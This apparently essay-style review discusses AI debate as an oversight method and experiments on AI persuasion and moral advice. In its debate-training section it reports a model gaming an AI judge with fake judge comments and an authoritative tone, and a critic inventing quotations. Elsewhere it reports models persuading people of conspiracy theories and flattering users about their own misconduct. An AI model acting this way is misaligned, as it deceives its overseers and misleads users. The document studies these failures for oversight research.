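This only works if the 1% is measured on the questions that debaters raise. A judge may be wrong on 1% of the questions people ordinarily put to her, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards questions she gets wrong. The proposal acknowledges this problem and treats the judge's error rate as an assumption in either case.

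A commenter asked how to measure the error rate on questions without known answers. One suggestion was to compare the judge with a larger, more expert team that has more time. Another was to raise the allowance for error until debates stop producing useful results and then lower it slightly, which its proposer described as not an amazing option. On moral questions, the first method would show how much the judge's answers differ from those of a more careful panel, though the panel could make the same mistake.

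A mistaken value premise is also likely to affect more than 1% of the questions. If a judge gives too little weight to the wishes of people with dementia, she will be wrong about the daughter's lie, the father's medicine, his money and where he should live. Bob would use up his allowance long before he had marked all these questions.

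## Whether persuasive AI has an advantage when it is right

A judge's mistakes would matter less if true claims were easier to argue for than false ones. Debaters trained only to win would then end up defending the truth, because that would be the easiest way to win. The truth advantage is how much easier true claims are to argue for than false ones, and researchers can measure it wherever they know the right answer.

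*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, gives reasons for and against expecting persuasive AI to have an advantage when it is right. True explanations fit what people have already observed and make accurate predictions. But a deceptive speaker can tailor an argument to appear to do the same without sticking to the facts. If the advantage is strong and grows with skill, very persuasive AI systems are less dangerous than they seem, but if there is none, they can make a convincing case for almost anything.

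### One AI and one listener

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved people's ratings, compared with a non-political chat, and how many points further the AI systems moved them.

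| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 competition debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The competition debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international tournament, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their conversations. After using it, they improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

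Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI systems won by supplying more information. The systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the competition debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

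That count includes false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues counted only the accurate ones, the figure fell to 75%, whereas one would expect it to rise if listeners were discounting falsehoods. Listeners who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied to them (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). The evidence is correlational and does not show why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

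In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's instructions were to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. The same skill would presumably raise money for a worse charity too, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested only Save the Children.

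Most of the persuasion faded. A follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Few of these changes of mind would pass the test of asking a judge the same question again later, though that does not show that the arguments were bad.

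Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say whether the AI systems were more persuasive when they were right, because policy questions like these have no known answer, but they can check the accuracy of individual claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger set of experiments with 76,977 people and 707 political issues, checked claims in detail. It also compared eight instructions for how to persuade. Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

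About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made the AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade the listener most, and had the AI send that one. For the open models they tested, this raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. This method resembles debate training without an opponent, since replies are chosen only for their effect on the listener.

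The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims did not predict persuasiveness after they controlled for the total number of claims. A model that is trying to say as much as possible may make false claims because it runs out of true ones. In these data, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so any advantage from being right was probably small.

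### Arguing for and against the same claim

The most direct test is to have an AI argue both sides of a question that has an answer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued either for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed about 91% of the theories as false, so the AI was nearly always right when it argued against one.

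| Model | Change in belief after the AI argued for the theory | Change in belief after the AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as OpenAI released it | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The effects in the two directions are statistically indistinguishable in the first two rows, and the last three rows show no consistent advantage for either side. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it was misleading them, thought it told them more that was new, and trusted AI more afterwards. This is partly because they had picked theories they found somewhat credible, so an AI that argued against the theory was disagreeing with them.

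Large changes of mind did favour the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The case against a theory also had a larger effect on what people were willing to say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that proportion by less than 9 points, whichever model made the case. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe. If so, truth might have more of an advantage when judges have to publish and defend their verdicts, but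 the experiment didn't test this.

The most encouraging result is in the third row of the table. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to persuade people of a theory by roughly two-thirds but left its ability to persuade them against one almost unchanged. With this instruction, it failed to make the case for the theory in 15% of conversations, often because it started presenting facts and ended up arguing the other way. Even when it did make the case, it had only 64% of the effect it had without the instruction. GPT-5.2, without any such instruction, usually argued against the theory it was asked to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a system that has a truth advantage even when listeners do nothing to create one, but the advantage lasts only as long as the developers want it to.

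An accurate speaker can also mislead. In the first three experiments, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations where the AI promoting the theory made the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, an AI could truthfully tell the daughter that her father has slept better since she began lying to him, but leave out that his doctor changed his medicine the same week.

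### What an opponent adds

The case for debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, not on truth being persuasive by itself. In all these conversations, nobody was there to refute the AI. Costello and colleagues later told participants who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. A debater would find this effect harder to produce, because it lacks the researchers' authority when it tells the judge that the other side has been lying.

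In the first experiment, the AI made about 13 substantive checkable claims per conversation, and 26.5% of its claims were plainly false when it was promoting a theory. That would give an opponent roughly three false claims to expose. When the AI was instructed to be accurate, 5.9% of about 12 claims were false, or fewer than one per conversation, so an opponent would mostly have to win by pointing out what it had omitted.

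In early experiments on debate, judges needed help because they had to answer questions about long stories that the debaters had read and they had not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters, and judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time after consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters. AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

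Much of this success came from hiding the story from the judges. A debater with the right answer could quote a passage that supported it, and one with the wrong answer usually had nothing as good. The 2024 review criticised the set-up of a 2023 experiment for giving truth a built-in advantage. When the judges can read the story, the benefit of debate shrinks. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton, found smaller gains for debate over consultancy. Its tests included maths, coding and logic problems where nothing was hidden from the judge.

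Consultancy was also a weak baseline. In many of these comparisons, the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. If consultants could choose which answer to defend and were right 70% of the time, the same judge would score 70%. Part of debate's lead could therefore come from making consultants defend answers they would not have chosen.

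Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both advantages in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the first model defended its own solution and there was no critic. The researchers scored the judges on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approved everything would score poorly.

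The critic raised the judge's score in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, by 14.0 points in two and 15.7 in the third. A simpler prompt cut one of these gains to 7.3 points. The critic made no significant difference in the other two pairings. Where it helped, it did so mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

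Elasky and colleagues think that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats what it says as a claim to check. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did less checking once they had a critic. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, verified the solution itself in 67% to 82% of the consultancy verdicts it got right, but in only 16% to 31% of the debate verdicts it got right, where it tended to report what the critic had said instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later version of the results by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds maths problems and reports that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability. Irving and Askell had guessed that human judges have such a threshold.

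In the pairings where debate helped, the judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they read the exchanges after the critic's first statement. This doesn't fit well with the long chains of objection and reply that the 2018 proposal relies on, though those chains may matter more when an answer is too complicated to check in one step. Human judges may also gain more from debate than AI judges do, as they did in the experiment by Carro and colleagues.

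### Training debaters to win

Most experiments put finished models into debates, but the 2018 proposal was to use debate to train them. Training is a harder test because the system tries millions of arguments and keeps whatever the judge rewards. The usual problem is reward hacking, in which a system learns to earn a high score without doing the task well. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early success: judges were 4 percentage points more accurate after the models were trained to debate, while training a consultant model to persuade the judge showed no such gain.

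In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style maths questions using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. One copy of the model, Alice, writes a solution, and another copy, Bob, argues that it is wrong. A much weaker model then votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

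When they trained Alice without Bob, her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to win over the judge by other means, such as writing in an authoritative tone or declaring a problem flawed. She also inserted fake comments from the judge, and by the time training was 60% complete, she did this in almost every answer.

Alice reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% with Bob arguing against her, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her directly for correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. This gain in peak accuracy is small, but it is more important that her accuracy did not fall afterwards. On a moral question, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked, because there would be no correct answers to compare with, so a method that stays near its best without monitoring would be especially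 valuable.

Bob did not behave like an honest critic, however. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning but also made trivial objections to the wording of problems. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode this because he earned more reward by attacking them. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable, though she also used capital letters and accusations.

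The gains also depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues limited him to 150 words or fewer, which may also have stopped him from explaining subtle mistakes. They think a critic will learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrain it. They also report that when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier maths problems, accuracy rose while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

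Bob may not need to be honest for the method to work. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as he can whatever the truth. After training, people would use only Alice's first answer, so the method has to teach her to write solutions that survive his attacks. The argument is reasonable for maths, where a correct solution has an answer to each attack, but it is less clear that a correct moral view does too.

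In a separate test, the researchers gave Bob the correct verdicts on solutions to maths problems and rewarded him for persuading the judge of them. Even with the correct verdicts, he was slow to learn how to convince the judge, though he learned quickly to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was his only task.

### What a moral argument can point to

Whenever a second AI improved the verdicts, it could point to something the judge could check, such as a sentence in a story, an input that made a program fail or a missing step in a calculation. Some moral arguments also include claims that can be checked. If Alice tells the daughter that her father has slept better since the lie began, Bob can reply that the father's medicine changed the same week, and the daughter can look at the chart. Bob has then exposed a misleading argument made up of true statements, which an instruction to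 be accurate might not have prevented. Truth probably has an advantage here, as in the hidden-story experiments, because the judge can check the evidence.

A judge can also check arguments about consistency against her own views. If Bob says that she condemned the nurse who lied to her father, she can remember whether she did. A false claim that her views conflict should be as easy to refute as a false claim that a proof is missing a step. But she can't check a chart to find out whether a difference between the nurse's lie and her own matters.

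When Alice and Bob disagree about a value premise, neither can show that the other is mistaken. Elasky and colleagues' second condition then fails, because the judge can take Bob's statement as testimony or compare it with her own view, but she cannot check it. Nobody can tell whether the first condition holds, because measuring whether a critic recognises correct value premises better than the judge does would require a list of correct ones. A moral realist can still believe that some critics are better at this, but would need another way to find out which.

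Careful debaters may make this problem more visible. Under the 2018 rules, a debater loses if the opponent exposes a flaw in any of its arguments, so Alice has a reason to drop the claim about sleep before Bob can attack it. Stronger debaters would make fewer checkable mistakes, so the debate would depend more on the value premises that remain.

Debate could still help with value premises in a more modest way. An AI system talking to one person can make 37 claims for one side while she hears nothing for the other. In a debate between equally capable systems, both sides can supply information at the same speed, so the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found should largely cancel out. The judge would at least hear the best case for each weighting. This removes an advantage unrelated to truth, but it doesn't make the better view more likely to win.

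Kenton and colleagues name value judgements among the tasks that most need debate, but they warn that without an objective answer, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell plausible or flattering arguments from sound ones. Suppose that in training, a debater wins more and more often on questions about how to treat people with dementia. It may have found better reasons, learned how this judge weighs honesty, or learned which phrases sway the judge, and its reward would be the same in each case.

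For tasks without checkable answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge as a stand-in for the truth. Comparing the two judges' verdicts could reveal whether a debater was fooling the weaker judge about the father's sleep. But if the judges disagreed about how much honesty matters, the comparison would not show which of them was right. Researchers could also mix in questions like the one about applicants' names, where they know part of the answer. If verdicts on those questions got worse during training, they would know that the debaters had learned to exploit the judge. But the debaters could exploit her on the questions that nobody can check without making those verdicts worse.

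## How a conversation with one AI changes moral judgements

Most people who ask an AI system a moral question talk to only one system, as the daughter did when she asked about lying to her father. In experiments, researchers can measure whether such a conversation changed a person's judgement and whether the person noticed, but usually not whether the judgement improved.

### A unanimous group and a machine with reasons

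In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people sometimes give an answer they can see is wrong if everyone before them has given it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), from the neuroscience laboratory of Sberbank, a large Russian bank, applied his method to moral questions and added an AI. They gave 165 people 18 dilemmas modelled on the trolley problem. In one, a firefighter can rescue five children only by breaking a window and knocking a man off the sill to his death. Participants rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (absolutely necessary), first aloud and then on a private form.

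A control group heard nobody else's opinion. Some of the other participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answer, and each participant spoke after four of the actors. The rest heard what they believed was an AI, though it was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice. Half of them heard only an answer, and half also heard a sentence or two of philosophy, for example that one option keeps more people alive. The scripted answers went against commonly accepted norms on 12 of the 18 dilemmas.

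| Who gave the scripted answers | Average distance from the "predicted" answers | Spoken and written answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Six people who agreed | 1.12 | 56.15% of the time |
| AI with brief reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

Venerina and colleagues take a lower distance to mean more conformity. On that reading, the AI with reasons moved people about as much as the group did, and clearly more than the AI without reasons (p = 0.001). The difference between the group and the AI with reasons was not significant (p = 0.60), but with about 41 people in each condition, this doesn't show that their effects were equal. Given the standard error, the group's effect could have been larger by about 0.4, which is nearly the difference between the group and the AI without reasons.

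The preprint is also inconsistent on two points. Venerina and colleagues write that the "predicted" answers came from the control group, in which case a low distance would mean that people had resisted the pressure. Their opposite reading, that a low distance means people were swayed, is probably right, because participants who heard the AI without reasons dismissed it in interviews as soulless or badly trained. They also describe the scripted answers as following moral rules against doing harm, but conclude that the AI's reasons pushed people towards counting lives, so we can't tell which moral view the AI was promoting.

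The most striking result is that people in the video call often agreed aloud and then wrote something else, whereas people who heard the AI almost always wrote what they had said. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons had changed people's minds, and that the change might outlast the experiment. The first inference is plausible, but the match between spoken and written answers is weak evidence for it by itself, since people have little reason to hide their opinion from a recording. The answers matched just as often with the AI that gave no reasons, which persuaded hardly anyone. The experiment did not test whether the change lasts, because participants filled in the form right after speaking and nobody asked them again later. In the British policy conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up, most of the AI's effect had disappeared within months.

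It is also unclear whether the AI's brief reasons persuaded people or only made it seem like an authority. One participant said he had thought an act categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that everyone involved was in the same position, which sounds like being persuaded by a reason. Another agreed that the AI knew more about morality than he did, because its makers had built the basic principles into it, which sounds like deferring to an expert. Researchers could test this by having the AI give reasons that sound equally philosophical but have no bearing on the case. If people changed their judgements just as much, the reasons were working only as a sign of authority.

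### Advice that people don't notice taking

An earlier experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), tested whether people know how much an AI has influenced them. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one of the six. Participants then judged either the switch or the bridge version of the trolley problem.

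The advice shifted judgements in both cases, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority view. The effect was almost the same whether Krügel and colleagues attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor". Most participants (80%) said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but only 67% thought the same of other participants. Yet the judgements people said they would have made alone still depended on which advice they had read.

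The experiment recruited 1,851 people, but Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was, a rule they had announced in advance. This probably excluded many people who had skimmed the advice and ignored it, so the effect on ordinary readers may be smaller. Participants also read a transcript of someone else's exchange, so they could not reply.

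Later work has had broadly similar results. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as an expert's, although it didn't influence every decision, and those based on negative emotions were especially hard to change. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that many people changed their judgement on the switch and bridge cases after reading an AI's counterargument, and that the proportion who did so didn't differ significantly between the two cases. The experiment had no group that received counterarguments from a person, so it can't show whether it mattered that they came from an AI.

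If people can't tell what changed their minds, the daughter's feeling that she would have reached her new view anyway is poor evidence that she would have. Writing down her judgement and her reasons before asking would have given her a better check.

### Why people argue back less

People seem to object less to a bad argument when they think it comes from a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments on this by Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, and a colleague. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to another person and others that they were talking to an AI. In both cases, an AI wrote the replies and always argued against the participant's initial position.

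People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words like "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and ended up more persuaded. Tomaino thinks that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying when the other side won't budge. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said that it had no real opinions or only those someone had programmed into it. Arguing back makes people come up with reasons for their own view, which strengthens it, so people who don't argue back are easier to persuade.

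To test this explanation, the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. People then argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a message that participants couldn't answer, the AI no longer had an advantage.

Other researchers explain the effect differently. Tormala and Lu found that people are more open to an opposing message if they believe an AI wrote it, because they consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them (Stanford University, 2025). That explanation should also apply to one-way messages, but Tomaino found no advantage there. The results of Krügel and colleagues fit Tomaino's account better, since their participants could not reply to what they read and the label hardly mattered. In an experiment reported by the magazine Reason, people argued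 online with an unidentified opponent, and those who believed it was an AI moved further towards its view. The researchers speculated that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, so being persuaded may instead have led people to believe their opponent was a machine.

An AI can persuade people without being labelled as an AI or an expert. In *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief discussed it with ChatGPT. Some believed they were talking to ChatGPT, some to an expert and some to a fellow participant. Their certainty fell in all three groups.

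Tomaino's example was exercise, and people may defend their moral views against a machine more readily than their exercise habits. If the effect carries over to moral views, a conversation with one AI is a worse test of them, because nobody else is there to object. If the daughter had been trying to win the argument, she might have remembered her promise never to humour her father during it, instead of an hour later. But people who argue back strengthen whatever view they started with, right or wrong, so a listener who argues less may also consider a good objection more fairly.

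People are also partly wrong to believe that an AI can't be persuaded. Many of the AI debaters that Carro and colleagues tested gave up their own answer to suit the judge. Chatbots do something similar in ordinary conversation, often agreeing with users who haven't argued for their view.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this habit in advice about personal conflicts. Across a large set of questions, 11 AI models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than human advisers did. The set included 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" in which the commenters had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

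Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom the forum had judged at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. All participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

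| Experiment | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, AI's tone varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, adviser's identity varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each figure is the average rating after the flattering AI minus the average after the critical one. People also wrote letters to the other party in the conflict, and they apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after critical advice and 50% after flattering advice. Telling people that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but did not change how much it influenced them.

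The comparison can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism, because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition. They left it out because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd's verdict suggests that the flattered participants moved the wrong way. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and some of the people whom the critical AI persuaded to apologise may not have been at fault.

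In an exploratory analysis, the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to address that person's perspective. This is a flaw in moral advice even when the verdict is right. Someone deciding whether to keep lying to her father, for example, should at least hear what he might say about it.

Cheng and colleagues point out that an AI can flatter a user while contradicting her. If someone says "I think I did something wrong" and the AI answers that she did what was right for her, it rejects her statement but approves of her conduct. Similarly, the AI refuted the daughter's claim that lying is always wrong, and she ended up with permission to keep lying. Someone who counted only explicit disagreements would have classified the AI as critical.

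Making an AI more critical may not help much. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports a University of Michigan experiment in which 482 American adults chose what to do in an imagined personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. An AI then supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made them more confident, but a challenge did not significantly reduce their confidence. The people it challenged found the AI more machine-like, thought it understood emotions less well, and were less interested in using it for such conversations again.

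This seems to conflict with the Russian experiment, where an AI that disagreed with common opinion persuaded people. The difference may be due to timing, since the Michigan participants had already chosen and rated their confidence when the AI replied, while Venerina and colleagues' participants heard from the AI before they answered. The Michigan dilemmas were also closer to ordinary life than the trolley problem is. Someone who has told the same lie every evening for months is more committed to her choice than anyone in either study.

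Flattery may persist for commercial reasons. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the flattering replies as better, put more trust in the AI that gave them, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that trains its model on users' ratings will therefore tend to get a model that agrees with users.

### Conversations that may help

Some results are more encouraging. Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments in which 1,035 people talked to chatbots that opposed their most polarised political views, using various styles of communication. In both, people's views on the issue became less polarised. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that AI persuasion is good news, partly because the AI's most frequent strategies in a large experiment on the 2024 US presidential race were politeness and evidence. He concedes that this is less surprising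 because the researchers had told the models to argue respectfully. These studies show that people will listen to a civil opponent, even on subjects where many observers assume they won't. But a less extreme opinion, such as that of an abolitionist who moved towards the middle in 1850, isn't always a more considered one.

A study of university teaching provides a good human baseline. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read a philosophy article, could watch a video, and attended a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant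 receipts for 495 of the students. Among the meat group's larger purchases, 52% included meat before the class and 45% did afterwards, while the charity group's figure stayed at 52%.

Moral argument can change what people do when nobody is watching them for an experiment, as it did for students who took a class on the ethics of eating meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues, who studied the class, could not tell which part of the teaching worked. The students had time, a text they could reread and classmates who might disagree, which a chat with a single AI usually lacks. Most studies of AI conversation only measure a rating given minutes later, though one AI did persuade people to give real money to Save the Children. The change in the students' purchases doesn't show that the argument was sound, and someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat would say the class misled them.

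### Asking, listing both sides, or arguing

In most of these experiments, the AI argued for a view. Krügel and colleagues would prefer chatbots to decline questions that need a moral stance or, better, to give arguments on both sides with a warning. They admit that a chatbot may miss everyday dilemmas, which don't look like trolley problems. They also suggest that users learn to ask for alternative arguments.

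Listing both sides protects the user from hearing only half the case, but its effect is not neutral. Cheng and colleagues' difficulty with neutral replies suggests that someone already doing the thing in question may take a balanced list as permission to continue. If the daughter reads three reasons for the lie and three against it, she will probably repeat the lie that evening. The list also makes the two sides look about equally strong, which is misleading if the question is whether a personal trainer may invent his certifications.

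The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020 that AI should act as a Socratic assistant, which asks questions and leaves the conclusion to the user. It would ask what evidence supports a factual claim, what the user means by a word like "harm", whether her conclusion follows from her premises, and whether she can accept what else it implies. They contrasted it with systems that would give people moral answers or work them out from values people had entered beforehand. Krügel and colleagues saw their results as a disappointment for such hopes, but their participants read a verdict with arguments attached, so the experiment tested advice rather than questioning.

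An AI that only asks questions can still steer a user's judgement. The system that changed the daughter's mind began by asking about the man with the knife. Had it instead asked how she would feel if her own children told her such a lie every evening, the conversation might have ended differently. A user can spot a bias in a statement more easily than in the choice of a question.

If Tomaino is right that people strengthen their views by producing reasons for them, an AI that keeps asking "Why do you think that?" could leave people more attached to the view they arrived with. Asking "What would your brother say to that?" might have the opposite effect. The success of a Socratic design may therefore depend mainly on whose reasons its questions draw out. Current systems may also not be especially good at asking questions. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025)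 compares GPT-4 with human persuaders on choices such as going vegan, and reports that the humans were better at asking questions to learn about the other person. GPT-4 wrote about eight sentences for every two from a human persuader, and it persuaded partly by giving practical help such as recommending vegan brands.

None of these experiments compares the three designs on the same dilemmas. Researchers could do so without knowing the right answers by secretly instructing the AI to favour one side. For each design, half of the participants would talk to an AI instructed to favour the lie, and half to one instructed to favour honesty. Suppose, using invented figures, that the two halves rate the lie 5.2 and 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 7 after the AI argues, and 4.4 and 4.0 after it asks questions. The gap would be 2.1 points for arguing and 0.4 for asking, so the AI's leaning would affect users'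 judgements about five times as much when it argues.

A small gap could also mean that the conversation did nothing, so researchers would need to check whether people understood the question better afterwards, for instance by asking them to state the best case against their own view. If the gap was small and those answers improved, the AI would have helped people think without deciding for them.

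## What happens when people hold different values

Even if an AI system helped the daughter and her brother think without steering either of them, they might still disagree about the lie. One way to get past such a disagreement is to ask more people. Researchers could show a debate to a jury and take the majority's verdict, and for questions of fact there is a good mathematical reason to do so.

### Why extra judges help with facts

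Suppose the judges have to decide whether the father sleeps better because of his new medicine. Each judge is right 60% of the time, and the judges make mistakes independently. The majority of three judges is right if all three are right (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432), so it is right 64.8% of the time. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that this figure keeps rising as the jury grows and approaches 100%.

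| Judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If judges are more often wrong than right, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

Real judges' mistakes are rarely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points to shared evidence, concepts and distractions, which lead people to make the same mistakes. Judges who read the same debate share nearly all their evidence. If each judge is right 70% of the time in the three-quarters of debates that are helpful, but only 30% of the time in the quarter that are misleading, each judge is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 11 judges is right about 71% of the time, and no jury, however large, can do better than 75%,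 because a large jury almost always gets the misleading debates wrong. Giving each judge a separate debate would help if the debaters made different mistakes, which copies of one AI system probably wouldn't.

### Why the same sum does not work for values

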